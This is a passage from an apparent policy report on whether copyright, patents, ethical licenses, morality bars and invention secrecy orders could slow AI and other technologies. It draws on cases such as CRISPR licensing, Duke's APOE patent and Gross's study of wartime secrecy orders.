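As discussed in the previous section, fees that only large companies can afford would hurt competition without slowing frontier AI much. A supporter could reply that fewer competitors might find it easier to agree on a slower pace. Congress could reduce the harm to competition by exempting small and nonprofit developers, as long as larger companies couldn't use the exempt developers' models or data to avoid the rule.

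### Training in another country

A company could also train its models in a country with looser law, such as Japan or Singapore, where broad copyright exceptions cover AI training. A British case shows that this can work. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, according to Tobitt (2025), in *Publishers versus AI*. Getty also argued that the finished model was an infringing copy, but the judge disagreed because the model doesn't store or reproduce the photographs.

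A court in Munich took the opposite view in a case brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German music rights society. It found that GPT-4 contained song lyrics in its weights, the numbers a model learns during training. This was enough to justify an injunction as well as damages, according to The Decoder's *Encyclopedia Britannica sues OpenAI for training on nearly 100,000 articles without permission*. If the model itself is a copy, a company that trained it abroad would still infringe copyright by using it in Germany, so training abroad reliably avoids liability only if courts at home follow the British view.

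Courts elsewhere have also refused to let companies avoid a lawsuit by arguing that their servers are abroad. In July 2026, the Delhi High Court rejected that argument from OpenAI in a case brought by the news agency ANI, partly because accepting it would help infringers evade Indian law, as Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) explains. An appeals court in Ontario has let Canadian news organizations sue OpenAI there, according to Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026).

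These rulings decide only that the courts may hear the cases. The Delhi court then refused ANI's request for a temporary injunction. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that the court provisionally treated training as research that Indian law allows if the material comes from lawful sources. So a company that trains abroad may have to defend itself at home, but it has a good chance of winning.

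A frontier developer that moves its training to another country needs an enormous data center and a reliable power supply there, and building them can take years. Companies that already rent computing power in several countries could move much sooner. A license requirement in the United States would therefore slow American developers most at first, and less as they shifted their training elsewhere.

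### Replacing human text

Developers can also train on synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write. The publishers in the New York case calculated from OpenAI's published prices that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800. At that rate, the 11 trillion words in a collection like Llama 3's would cost about $150 million, much less than it would probably cost to license the same amount of human writing.

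The quality of synthetic data is more of a problem than its cost. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that when each generation of models learns only from the output of the last, the models lose rare information and end up writing nonsense. Mixing in human text helps prevent this. For mathematics and programming, developers can also have a program check the answers and keep only the correct ones. Synthetic data can't cover new events, so a model would still need news from another source.

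The main weakness of synthetic data as a way around a license requirement is that generating it takes a good model. OpenAI could use its existing models, which it trained on copyrighted text, to write material for the next ones. A newcomer would have to buy such text, and leading developers generally forbid customers to use their models' output to build a competitor. Unless courts also restricted models trained on the output of infringing ones, a license requirement introduced now would slow the current leaders less than it would have in 2022.

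### Sobel's "copyright accelerationism"

The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel also wants courts to enforce copyright strictly against AI companies, but his aim is to speed up a crisis in copyright law. He calls his proposal "copyright accelerationism", a name unrelated to wanting faster AI or to the accelerationist reading of national goals.

Copyright automatically covers almost everything people write, draw or photograph, including emails and holiday snapshots, and it usually lasts 70 years after the author's death. People infringe it constantly, and the system is tolerable mainly because owners rarely sue. Sobel thinks that if courts applied the same rules strictly to powerful technology companies, the companies would have a strong reason to press Congress for a narrower copyright law, which could benefit everyone.

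If the plan worked, AI might slow down while the strict rules lasted, but looser rules would follow. How long the delay lasted would depend on how quickly Congress acted, and companies losing money, with a president on their side, would push hard for a quick change. People who want to slow AI could support Sobel's first step but would have to oppose the second.

The plan could also fail. Judges can enforce copyright strictly against AI training only where the training isn't fair use, and in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* they held that it was. Even if the companies lost, Congress might exempt them or give them a compulsory license, and leave everyone else under the old rules. That would end the slowdown without the reform that Sobel wants.

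## Holding patents to restrict a technology

A patent can restrict a technology more tightly than copyright can, because its owner can sue even a rival who invented the same thing independently. Some scientists and research institutes have used or tried to use patents to stop others from doing things they considered harmful. A few people want to do the same for AI.

### Refusing a license or attaching conditions

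A patent holder who wants nobody to use an invention can refuse to license it. If she objects only to some uses, she can grant an ethical license, which forbids the uses she thinks harmful.

If a seed company with such a license uses the invention in a way the license forbids, the patent holder can sue for breach of contract, and usually for infringement too, because the company never had permission for that use. The patent holder may also be able to cancel the license, which could force the company to give up its other products based on the invention. Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017) note in *The rise of the ethical license* that a license can also include penalties. Professional guidelines have less force because courts usually can't enforce them.

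The condition binds only licensees, but a company without a license may not use the invention at all. If a whole field depends on the invention, one patent holder can therefore set rules for every company in it. This costs her some income, since licensees generally get a discount for accepting restrictions.

### The Broad Institute's rules for CRISPR

CRISPR is a tool for changing an organism's DNA at chosen places. The Broad Institute, a research center in Massachusetts, holds important patents on it. In September 2016, the seed company Monsanto licensed them for use in crops. Issi Rozen, the Broad's chief business officer, set out three restrictions on agricultural licenses in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*.

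Licensees may not make gene drives, which pass a gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring so that it spreads through a wild population. A gene drive might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it could also disrupt ecosystems. Licensees also may not create sterile "terminator" seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. And they may not modify tobacco, except for basic research or to make other products, such as medical proteins.

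The license probably didn't slow Monsanto down. Its head of biotechnology, Tom Adams, said that gene drives and terminator genes "are not things we wanted to do with the technology anyway", according to Scientific American's *Monsanto Nets First CRISPR License to Modify Crops*. People had proposed terminator seeds more than 30 years earlier, but no company had ever sold them, and a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium in 2000.

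The restrictions could still matter if a licensee changed its mind or a less cautious company wanted to use CRISPR. At first, such a company might have avoided them by turning to a rival group that claimed its own CRISPR patents. Jennifer Doudna, a member of that group, had cofounded Caribou Biosciences, which was working on crops with DuPont. DuPont wouldn't say whether their agreement allowed gene drives. The Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* explains that the Broad and DuPont's seed business later began offering their patents together, with the same three restrictions. That made the restrictions harder to avoid, though companies could still edit crops with older tools such as TALENs.

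The Broad also refuses to license its patents for human germline editing, which makes changes that children inherit. Its 2014 license to Editas Medicine contains a similar ban and also bars the company from modifying animal cells to create organs for human transplants. The Broad's policy did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth. Chinese authorities punished him severely.

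These controls largely do not apply to universities. According to the Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems*, academic and nonprofit researchers need no written license, while companies have signed more than 200 non-exclusive ones. The Broad therefore has more control over commercial use than over the experiments that come before it.

### Duke University and Alzheimer's tests

In 1993, Allen Roses and his team at Duke University linked a variant of the APOE gene to late-onset Alzheimer's disease. The variant raises the risk, but many people who have it never get the disease. Duke patented the discovery and licensed it exclusively to the company Athena Diagnostics. Roses wanted doctors to test only patients who already had dementia, not healthy people worried about their future.

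Roses told researchers that he had sought the patents only to prove he made the discovery first, according to case studies of gene patents that the NIH, the US government's medical research agency, published for a federal advisory committee. Restricting the test became a goal when Duke licensed it.

Duke enforced the restriction in 2008. In March of that year, Smart Genetics, which had a sublicense from Athena, began selling a risk test online to healthy people for $399, and later for $249. According to Stanford Law School's *Using Patents as a Gavel*, Roses alerted Duke, which told the company it was violating the license terms. Smart Genetics had closed by October.

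Healthy people could still learn their APOE status elsewhere. McCaffrey (2008), in *Controversial ApoE Testing Ends*, pointed out that genome scans revealing it were sold by 23andMe in California and deCODE Genetics in Iceland, where Duke had no patent. Graceful Earth, which also offered herbal supplements and pet hair analysis, sold an APOE test for $280, apparently without a license.

When 23andMe announced an Alzheimer's report in 2011, Roses publicly reminded it of Duke's patent. The next year, the Supreme Court's decision in *Mayo v. Prometheus* cast doubt on patents for tests based on natural relationships, such as the link between a gene and a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then delayed the product more than Duke had. In 2013, it ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its health tests, and it didn't approve the Alzheimer's report until 2017. Customers can still choose to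 see the report (23andMe, 2026).

Duke stopped one seller and may have discouraged others. But according to the NIH case study, demand would have been low anyway, because medical guidelines advised against predictive testing and focus groups showed little interest in a test that couldn't give a clear answer.

Patents on another genetic test are better evidence that a patent can delay a technology, although their holders weren't trying to prevent its use on ethical grounds. From 2002 to 2004, two successive license holders enforced patents on a test for long QT syndrome, an inherited heart condition that can kill, before they had a commercial test of their own. As a result, no certified clinical laboratory in the United States offered one for 18 months, and some patients may have gone untested.

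### Stuart Newman's chimeras

Stuart Newman, a biologist at New York Medical College, sought a patent on something he hoped nobody would make, whereas Duke and the Broad wanted people to use their patented inventions. In 1997, Newman applied for a US patent on human-animal chimeras, which are embryos and animals that combine human cells with those of other species, although he had not made any. He and the activist Jeremy Rifkin hoped either to win the patent and keep chimeras off the market for its full term, or to provoke a public debate about whether anyone should own such creatures.

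The Patent Office rejected the application, partly because some of the creatures would be too human, and Newman gave up in 2005. He got the debate he wanted, but without a patent he had no right to stop anyone from making such creatures. In 2017, scientists reported growing pig embryos that contained human cells, and in 2021 a team working in China reported monkey embryos with human cells.

Even a successful application might have achieved little. A patent filed in December 1997 would have expired in December 2017, and a US patent wouldn't have covered the work in China. Newman's application didn't directly slow any research, though its refusal may have made chimeras less attractive to investors.

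### Kevin Esvelt's plan for gene drives

Kevin Esvelt of MIT, who helped develop CRISPR gene drives, wanted to use patents to make researchers more open. He proposed requiring university scientists to disclose their plans before any gene drive experiment, according to the Genetic Literacy Project. They would also have to follow safety procedures that he and other scientists had agreed on in 2015 to keep modified organisms from escaping. MIT Technology Review's *Stop gene spills before they happen* reports that he coauthored Harvard's patent application on gene drives and was talking to lawyers at Harvard and MIT about also using the universities' basic CRISPR patents.

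This would slow careful laboratories only a little, by the time it takes to publish a plan and answer objections. The delay could be long for a project that local people opposed.

Esvelt's plan doesn't appear to have slowed any experiment. Five years later, *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021) still described it as a proposal. The Broad's policy of free academic use also works against the plan, which needed patent holders to give academics permission only if they agreed to openness.

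### Patents for blocking dangerous AI

*Patent Trolling to Save the World*, a forum post, takes Newman's approach further, though its author admits to knowing almost nothing about patent law. A patent troll is a firm that makes no products and earns money by suing companies over patents. An "activist" troll would invent a dangerous technique, patent it and refuse to let anyone use it. Or a nonprofit could buy the patents from inventors willing to sell cheaply for a good cause.

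The post's main AI example is FlashAttention, a faster way to run the central calculation in language models. The author argues that if an activist had patented it and kept companies from using it, AI would have been slower and less profitable, so fewer people would have worked on making it more powerful. But FlashAttention also speeds up safety research, and a patent holder would find it hard to block other uses without policing that research too.

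Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed a more moderate scheme in *Science*, called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement (CAITE). Schmit and Wagner explain it in *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights* (Undark, 2023). A copyleft license lets people reuse a work if they apply the same terms to whatever they make from it. Under CAITE, developers would share models and training data on ethical conditions, which might require users to assess and disclose risks, label deepfakes or report bias.

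The developers would also hand their enforcement rights to a single "quasi-governmental" body, which Schmit and Wagner call a "troll for good". It could fine violators, issue guidance, recall harmful models and reward whistleblowers. As more developers joined, companies that stayed out would lose access to more shared material. Schmit and Wagner leave open who would run the body and where it would be based.

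CAITE would do little to slow frontier AI unless the leading companies needed the shared material. These companies mostly build on their own models and can pay for data. A commenter on *How to troll for good*, a forum post about the scheme, feared that it would kill startups while the largest companies carried on.

The scheme also depends partly on how the dispute over fair use is resolved. If training on a public dataset is fair use, a developer doesn't need a copyright license for it and may be able to ignore the ethical conditions, unless it agreed to them in a contract. *The case for contextual copyleft* (2026) proposes a license that would extend terms from open-source code to the models trained on it, and this license faces the same problem. Conditions on downloading a finished model are easier to defend, because the user wants a copy of the model.

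### When a blocking patent backfires

Inventing and patenting a technology to block it works only if somebody else would have invented it within the patent's 20-year term. Suppose an activist files in year 0. If others would have invented the technology in year 5, the patent can delay its use by at most 15 years, until year 20. But if others would not have invented it until year 25, they can now use it when the patent expires in year 20, five years earlier than without the activist.

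If others would have invented the method *T* years after the patent was filed, the patent can delay it by at most 20 − *T* years. If this number is negative, the method arrives sooner than it would have without the patent.

The result is worse in countries where the activist has no patent, because anyone there can use the method freely once a patent office publishes the application, usually after 18 months. The table is based on immediate use.

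| Others would have invented it in | Where the patent applies | Where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | Up to 15 years later | 3.5 years sooner |
| Year 15 | Up to 5 years later | 13.5 years sooner |
| Year 25 | 5 years sooner | 23.5 years sooner |

An activist rarely knows which row applies. If the method would otherwise arrive in either year 5 or year 25, the patent delays it on average, in the country it covers, when the chance of year 5 is above 25 percent. This assumes that nobody finds a way around the patent. If a rival reads the application after 18 months and needs two years to design a version outside the claims, the technology arrives in year 3.5, earlier than if the activist had done nothing.

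In AI, competitors often reach the same idea within months, so the activist is unlikely to be 20 years ahead. But the Patent Office usually takes about two years to grant a patent. The activist can't stop anyone until it does, and by then frontier developers may have moved on to another method.

Buying an existing patent avoids much of this problem because the invention is already public. If the patent has 12 years left, the buyer can delay the invention's use by up to 12 years without having sped up its development. But a nonprofit that pays well for harmful inventions gives people a reason to create more of them.

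### Getting a patent without giving the method away

One commenter on the forum post warned that suing AI companies could push them to patent techniques they now keep secret, which would make those techniques public. This persuaded the post's author to give up on the idea for AI, though not for other fields.

Another commenter suggested patenting untested ideas and leaving the research to others. US law doesn't require a working prototype, but the application must teach a skilled reader how to make the invention work. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the Supreme Court held that an inventor who claims a broad class of inventions must enable readers to make and use the whole class. A patent too vague to help a dangerous developer is therefore probably invalid.

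Software methods are also harder to patent because the Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. A federal appeals court applied this rule to AI in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), rejecting patents that merely used standard machine learning on a new kind of data. A specific improvement in how a model learns is more likely to be patentable. Later in 2025, a Patent Office panel accepted that a Google DeepMind method for teaching a model new tasks without it losing old skills was more than an abstract idea. But competitors can more easily avoid a narrow patent on one training method by using a different method.

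### Catching and stopping an infringer

A patent holder can easily find a company that advertises a genetic test, but AI companies rarely reveal exactly how they train their models. The holder can make a company open its records only after she brings a convincing case, and she needs evidence of infringement to do that, so she might depend on a whistleblower.

Even some medical uses are hard to detect. The NIH case study notes that a laboratory could legally test the APOE gene to assess heart disease, and nobody outside would know if a doctor used the result to predict Alzheimer's.

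Lawsuits are also expensive. One forum commenter thought an activist troll would need hundreds of millions of dollars to change AI companies' behavior. The threat of a lawsuit can have some effect even if the patent is weak. *The mouse that trolled* (Bubela, Vishnubhakat and Cook-Deegan, 2015) describes a firm that sued 18 defendants over a gene mutation used in Alzheimer's research. All the suits eventually failed, but the defendants spent years in court and paid large legal fees. Such litigation hurts small defendants most, as the Ross case showed.

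A patent holder who wins an infringement suit may still not get an injunction. Besides the public interest, discussed earlier, *eBay v. MercExchange* requires her to show that she has suffered an injury that money can't repair and that an injunction is fair given the hardship to each side. An activist who sells nothing may struggle to show such an injury, since she has lost no customers. She could reply that money can't compensate her because her only aim was to prevent the technology's use, and the Supreme Court warned judges not to refuse injunctions automatically to patent holders who make no products.

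Her chances of getting an injunction would be uncertain at best. The legal scholar Christopher Seaman found that in the years after *eBay*, courts granted injunctions to firms that exist to enforce patents in only 16 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for other patent holders. Without an injunction, she could seek payment for the use of the technology but could not stop it.

### Users the patent can't stop

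The US government can use any patented invention without permission. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, the owner can only claim compensation from the government, and the same rule protects contractors who use the invention for the government with its consent. A blocking patent therefore can't stop the US military from using an AI technique, or a company from using it in authorized military work.

Other governments can grant compulsory licenses. An activist is especially exposed because the Paris Convention, an international treaty, lets countries grant them when an owner fails to use a patent. Countries must generally wait three years from the grant or four from the application, whichever is later. Many countries have such a "use it or lose it" rule, including India, where the forum post's author hoped to block polluting technologies. The United States broadly does not, and one commenter on the post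 assumed that this was true of patents in general.

Research exemptions are another concern in the post, but in the United States they are narrower than its author feared. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the general exemption doesn't cover research that furthers a university's business, which includes teaching and winning grants. Many European countries have a broader exemption for experiments on the invention itself. But patent holders often leave academics alone, as the Broad's policy shows, and suing them would be expensive and unpopular.

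Companies may also be able to avoid a US patent by working abroad. In *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the US rule against importing the products of a patented process covers physical goods but not information. A company could probably use a patented training method in another country and bring the resulting model's weights into the United States, as long as running the model didn't infringe a separate claim.

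These limits make a blocking patent most useful against a visible commercial product that has no good substitute and needs the US market. Genetic tests nearly fit this description before *Mayo*, whereas AI training methods are almost the opposite.

### Who should decide

When a patent gives real control, one owner can make a decision that affects millions of people who never chose that owner. Stanford Law School asks whether a single actor should have that power. Matthews, Brown and colleagues report in *The Role of Patents and Licensing* (2021) that an expert committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) considered license restrictions efficient compared with legislation, but "certainly not democratic". The committee still wanted the WHO to bring patent holders together to discuss ethical licenses.

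Guerrini and colleagues defend using patents to restrict a technology. They argue that a patent owner can act without waiting for a consensus, often understands the technology better than legislators do, and can fit the restrictions to each licensee. The restrictions also expire with the patent, which gives society time to agree on permanent rules. They see these private restrictions as a complement to public regulation, and want patent holders to publish them and the reasons for them.

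*Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* accepts most of these advantages but notes that patent owners can use the same power equally well for unethical purposes. An owner may also abandon her principles for a profitable offer, and a rival owner may have no such principles. The article warns that relying on private rules could make governments feel less urgency about writing public ones.

Duke's case supports the demand for accountability. By 2008, early results from a study of relatives of Alzheimer's patients suggested that learning their APOE status did them no psychological harm, and professional standards were beginning to relax. Researchers working for the federal advisory committee asked Duke twice that year whether its license could be adapted to the change. They learned only that Athena reported its number of tests to Duke. Duke may have been right to restrict the test in the 1990s,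 but the public had no way to make it reconsider.

On the other hand, a patent holder can already protect her profits by refusing to grant licenses. A rule against refusing on ethical grounds would leave her with most of that power and remove one of the better reasons for using it. The democratic objection is strongest when people reasonably disagree about a use and the patent covers a whole field. It is weaker when the patent holder temporarily bans a use that almost everyone opposes, especially if she publishes her terms and the government can override them.

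Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, wants governments to take over this role. The Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy calls for patent regulation in rapidly-advancing gene editing* (2018) summarizes the argument she made in *Nature*. In her plan, an advisory committee with members from health and environmental agencies, industry and the Patent Office would watch for important gene editing patents. The government could then refuse some patents and force the owners of others to grant licenses. She models the plan on how Congress treated atomic technology in the 1940s.

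A public committee would be more transparent and have a better claim to represent citizens. But *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* argues that the disputes that slow legislation would reappear inside the committee or in fights over who should sit on it. Parthasarathy's two main tools are compulsory licensing, which makes a technology easier to use, and refusing a patent, which leaves everyone free to use the technology unless another law forbids it. The government could block a harmful use through patents only by owning the patent or requiring its owner to impose conditions.

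*Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* proposes a version of the second approach. An ethics committee at the World Trade Organization would recommend restrictions, and any member country could make them a condition of granting or enforcing a patent. An owner who wanted protection in a large market would then have to apply the restrictions worldwide. This would partly solve the problem of borders, but it requires changing TRIPS, which members have amended only once. That amendment, which made it easier to export medicines to poor countries, took effect more than 11 years after governments agreed on it.

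## Refusing patents and keeping inventions secret

A government can also try to slow a technology by refusing to patent an invention, which makes it less profitable. Or it can withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret, which stops other people from learning about it.

### Europe's bar on immoral inventions

Article 53(a) of the European Patent Convention forbids patents on inventions whose commercial exploitation would be contrary to morality or "ordre public" (roughly, public policy). The European Patent Office applies this rule sparingly. Under *Matter contrary to "ordre public" or morality*, part of its guidelines for examiners, the rule excludes an invention only if the public would probably find it so abhorrent that a patent would be inconceivable, as with antipersonnel mines. It does not exclude an invention that people might abuse if the invention also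 has acceptable uses, as most AI methods do.

The rule is stricter for biotechnology. A 1998 European Union directive lists inventions that nobody may patent, including processes for cloning human beings and industrial or commercial uses of human embryos. Its preamble adds certain processes for making human-animal chimeras, so Newman's plan would probably have failed in Europe too. An EPO appeal board has since applied the ban to inventions not on the list. It held that an invention that offends human dignity can't be patented even if it has medical benefits, according to Mondaq's *The EPO Board of Appeal comments on the scope*.

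The best-known case concerns Oliver Brüstle, who held a German patent on immature nerve cells grown from human embryonic stem cells. Such cells might treat Parkinson's disease. Greenpeace asked a German court to annul the patent, and the dispute reached the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In *Oliver Brüstle v Greenpeace e.V* (2011), the court held that an invention is unpatentable if it depends on destroying human embryos, even if the destruction happened long before and the patent doesn't mention it. The court reasoned that applicants could otherwise avoid the rule by drafting their patents skillfully.

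The ruling didn't ban any research. The European Court of Justice noted that the directive does not regulate scientific work on embryos, and the directive's preamble states that patent law can't replace laws that restrict research. Germany already had such laws, which made most uses of embryos a crime and required official approval to import embryonic stem cells for research.

There is little evidence that the ruling slowed stem cell medicine. *Stem Cell Research Funding Policies and Dynamic Innovation* says only that concerns about embryos have "potentially limited" commercialization in the EU. Work in Brüstle's field continued, and in 2023 doctors in Sweden transplanted nerve cells grown from embryonic stem cells into a patient with Parkinson's.

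China also barred patents involving human embryonic stem cells on moral grounds, though it later relaxed its rules. By June 2019, applicants there had filed 9,292 applications for such patents, more than in any other country, but only 246 had led to patents, according to *From strict moral standards to ethical neutrality*. Many of the others may have failed for unrelated reasons. Still, the low chance of getting a patent didn't keep Chinese researchers out of the field.

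TRIPS limits how widely a country can use such a bar. A government may refuse a patent on grounds of morality, health or the environment only if it needs to prevent the invention's commercial exploitation in its territory. A country that denied patents to AI companies but let them keep selling the same technology would struggle to meet that condition.

### Moral utility and the atomic bomb

American courts once had a similar test. A patentable invention must be useful, and in 1817 Justice Joseph Story said this requirement excluded anything "injurious to the well-being, good policy, or sound morals of society". One of his examples was an invention to poison people. Later judges used this doctrine, called moral utility, to strike down patents on gambling machines and on a process that made cheap tobacco leaves look like better ones.

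The doctrine faded during the 20th century. In *Juicy Whip v. Orange Bang* (1999), a federal appeals court considered a drink dispenser with a display bowl that appeared to hold the drink, while the machine mixed each serving out of sight. The court held that fooling customers did not make the invention useless, and that Congress could exclude kinds of inventions from patenting. Morality now plays no meaningful role in US patent examination, according to Mondaq. Congress has banned patents on human organisms, but this doesn't affect most biotechnology.

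The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 banned patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. In 1954, when Congress opened nuclear power to private companies, it narrowed the ban to inventions useful only in atomic weapons. An inventor can therefore patent a reactor part that would also work in a bomb, but the patent gives no rights over its use in one.

Refusing patents on atomic weapons doesn't put the inventions into general use, because other laws keep the designs secret and forbid private companies to build the weapons. The exclusion mainly stops private owners from claiming rights over the government's weapons.

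### Patents as a reward for harmful inventions

The law professors Buccafusco and Weinstein (2024), in *Antisocial Innovation*, argue that governments should stop treating all innovation as good. They call an innovation antisocial if it benefits its makers or their clients but leaves society worse off. They divide the harms into six kinds:

- harm to individuals' health, wealth or well-being
- environmental damage
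- harm to competition, as when a monopolist redesigns a product to shut out rivals
- harm to workers, such as surveillance that tracks their keystrokes and bathroom breaks
- loss of privacy
- wider social harms, for instance to democracy or the fair distribution of resources

Environmental law sometimes follows the precautionary principle, which favors regulating a serious risk before anyone has proved it. Buccafusco and Weinstein say patent law follows an "Inverse Precautionary Principle" because it rewards new inventions whether or not they do harm. In practice, they write, the requirement that an invention be useful stops only impossible devices, such as perpetual motion machines. Inventors can easily patent tobacco additives and bump stocks, which let semi-automatic guns fire almost like machine guns.

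The market is poor at sorting good inventions from bad ones when buyers are addicted or when other people suffer the harm. The usual defense, that a patent is worth little if nobody wants the product, is therefore weaker in these cases. A patent may then lead a company to develop a harmful product that nobody would otherwise have developed. After California banned menthol cigarettes, some manufacturers switched to a synthetic chemical that produces the same cooling sensation. Suppose such a chemical costs $10 million to develop. If rivals could copy it immediately, the first company might earn only $6 million and wouldn't develop it. If a patent raised its earnings to $15 million, it would go ahead.

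Buccafusco and Weinstein consider it "almost certainly futile" to have patent examiners screen inventions for harm outside the drug industry, because examiners can't predict an invention's effects and one product may involve hundreds of patents. They would rather weaken patents in general and spend more on grants and prizes for beneficial work. They also want regulators to review more products before sale, including some financial products and workplace surveillance tools. In antitrust cases, they want judges to ask whether a monopolist's new product is a real improvement before accepting it as a justification for harming competitors.

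Their argument shows that patents can encourage harmful inventions, but not how often this happens. They imagine 100 inventions, of which 25 help society, 25 harm it by the same amount and 50 make little difference, and they suggest that granting no patents might then be better than granting all of them. That depends on which inventions would disappear. New drugs need expensive trials and are often easy to copy, so they depend heavily on patents. But a company can profit from a pricing algorithm by keeping it secret. Weakening all patents could therefore prevent some cures while barely affecting the algorithms.

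### When refusal backfires

Refusing a patent prevents an invention only if the inventor needs the patent to make a profit. If *C* is the cost of development, *N* the earnings without a patent and *P* the earnings with one, this happens when

*N* < *C* < *P*

The cigarette chemical meets this condition because its $10 million cost lies between $6 million and $15 million. If it cost only $4 million, the company would develop it even without a patent. Every rival could then sell it too, competition would lower the price, and more people would probably use it.

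Refusing a patent also comes too late to prevent the invention. By the time the patent office rejects an application, the inventor has already spent money developing the invention, and the office has often published the method. After the rejection, nobody can use a patent to restrict the invention, so refusal also rules out ethical licenses, which depend on that control.

Refusing AI patents could even speed up AI development. Frontier developers keep their training methods largely secret, so they don't depend much on patents to earn money from their models. Without patents, they would also face less risk of being sued by each other.

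### How a secrecy order works

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent Office must issue a secrecy order when the head of an interested agency decides that disclosing an invention would be "detrimental to national security" (Federal Register, 2025). While the order lasts, the office does not publish the invention or grant a patent. Inventors who reveal the invention without permission can lose their patent rights and go to prison. Each order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it. The inventor may appeal or seek compensation.

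The Patent Office had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. It imposed 356 new ones that year, up from 125 in 2023 and 45 in 2020. The Navy and the Air Force requested most of the 356. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a later total of 6,543 orders in force.

Most secrecy orders cover inventions developed with government support (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). In 2023, 25 of the 125 new orders applied to private inventors with no government backing, and in 2024 none of the new orders did. Such orders may violate the right to free speech, but as of 2013 nobody seemed to have challenged one in court (Federation of American Scientists, 2013). The government has not released its criteria, so outsiders can't tell exactly which technologies the orders cover.

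### The Second World War program

The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the Patent Office used them far more often. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) estimates that the office issued about 11,200 wartime orders, covering roughly one in 25 applications. Between 2005 and 2015, the rate was about one in 5,000. Gross identified 8,475 of the wartime orders in government records.

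During World War II, patent examiners sent defense-related applications to reviewers from four agencies. Any one agency could have an invention kept secret, but all four had to agree before the patent office lifted a secrecy order. On November 30, 1945, the office lifted nearly all the remaining orders. Fewer than 800 were left at the end of the year, mostly on nuclear energy.

Reviewers had chosen the more important inventions to keep secret, so simply comparing secret inventions with public ones would have been misleading. Gross therefore relied on differences in how long inventions stayed secret. Most orders ended together, so an invention from 1941 might have been secret for four years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret inventions from each year with public inventions of the same type and year. As a further check, he looked at about 13,000 patents that the reviewers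 had considered but not made secret.

The orders kept products off the market. Gross collected 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in catalogs from Du Pont, the largest US chemical manufacturer. About 10 percent of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 catalogs, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. Similarly, terms from secret patents became noticeably more common in books only from 1945.

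Secrecy also held back follow-on innovation. Among secret inventions by firms and individuals without government research contracts, those from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely than those from 1940 to be cited in a later patent. Patents that reviewers considered but did not make secret showed no such pattern. The effect came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original invention and then faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed later work without causing people to forget the inventions permanently. Clancy points out that the effect was concentrated in less influential inventions. Secrecy made it less likely that more than 10 later patents would use an invention's new terms, but had no detectable effect on whether more than 50 did, so this evidence gives little support for using secrecy to delay breakthroughs.

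Small and new firms were the most likely to leave a field after the war. A 10-point increase in the percentage of wartime applications made secret lowered the chance of patenting in that field in 1946–1950 by about 7 percentage points for firms with fewer than 20 patents before 1940, and by about 6 points for firms that entered the field during the war. Both groups still patented less in the late 1950s.

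Gross estimated a drop of about 2 points for large firms, but this was not statistically significant, and the data are consistent with anything from no drop to one of nearly 5 points. Firms that stopped patenting may have continued their research in secret. Gross thinks the small firms really did less research, because large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. If AI companies responded in the same way, secrecy orders would drive out startups before they slowed the leading developers.

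The effect of secrecy orders on whole fields is uncertain. The fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the total loss may have been small. But Gross had no good comparison group to show how fast they would have grown without the orders.

### Research inside government and work nobody patents

A secrecy order restricts the spread of knowledge more than it restricts the government's own research. Wartime inventors could still offer secret inventions to the government, and its research contractors could ask permission to share theirs with military suppliers. Gross detected no loss of later citations for the contractors' inventions. The government ordered secrecy for more than a third of radar applications, yet radar advanced rapidly during the war. It also kept patents from the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, secret after 1945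 while it continued to develop nuclear weapons. A rival can also continue its research. The Soviet Union developed its own bomb with the help of spies and tested it in 1949.

A secrecy order has no effect on inventions that nobody tries to patent. A company can avoid an order by keeping its method a trade secret, and a researcher can publish a paper without applying for a patent. At a meeting in August 1945, officials involved in the wartime program worried that a peacetime version would lead inventors to hide their work. In 2012, when the Patent Office asked for comments on using secrecy orders to protect US "economic security", industry groups warned that companies would do less research or stop applying for patents.

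AI developers would find it particularly easy to avoid secrecy orders, because they can sell access to a model without patenting how they trained it. A government that wanted to keep training methods from spreading would need rules that apply without a patent application, such as export controls or the secrecy laws for nuclear weapons.

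## What studies show about whether intellectual property slows innovation

Comparing patented inventions with unpatented ones reveals little about the effect of patents, because inventors tend to patent their best ideas, and good ideas attract follow-on innovation anyway. Economists therefore look for natural experiments, in which a war, a court or a policy change removes the rights to some inventions but not to similar ones. Gross's study of wartime secrecy orders used this approach. Most such studies count the later patents or papers that cite an invention, which measures how much people built on it but not how far the technology advanced.

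### Human genes

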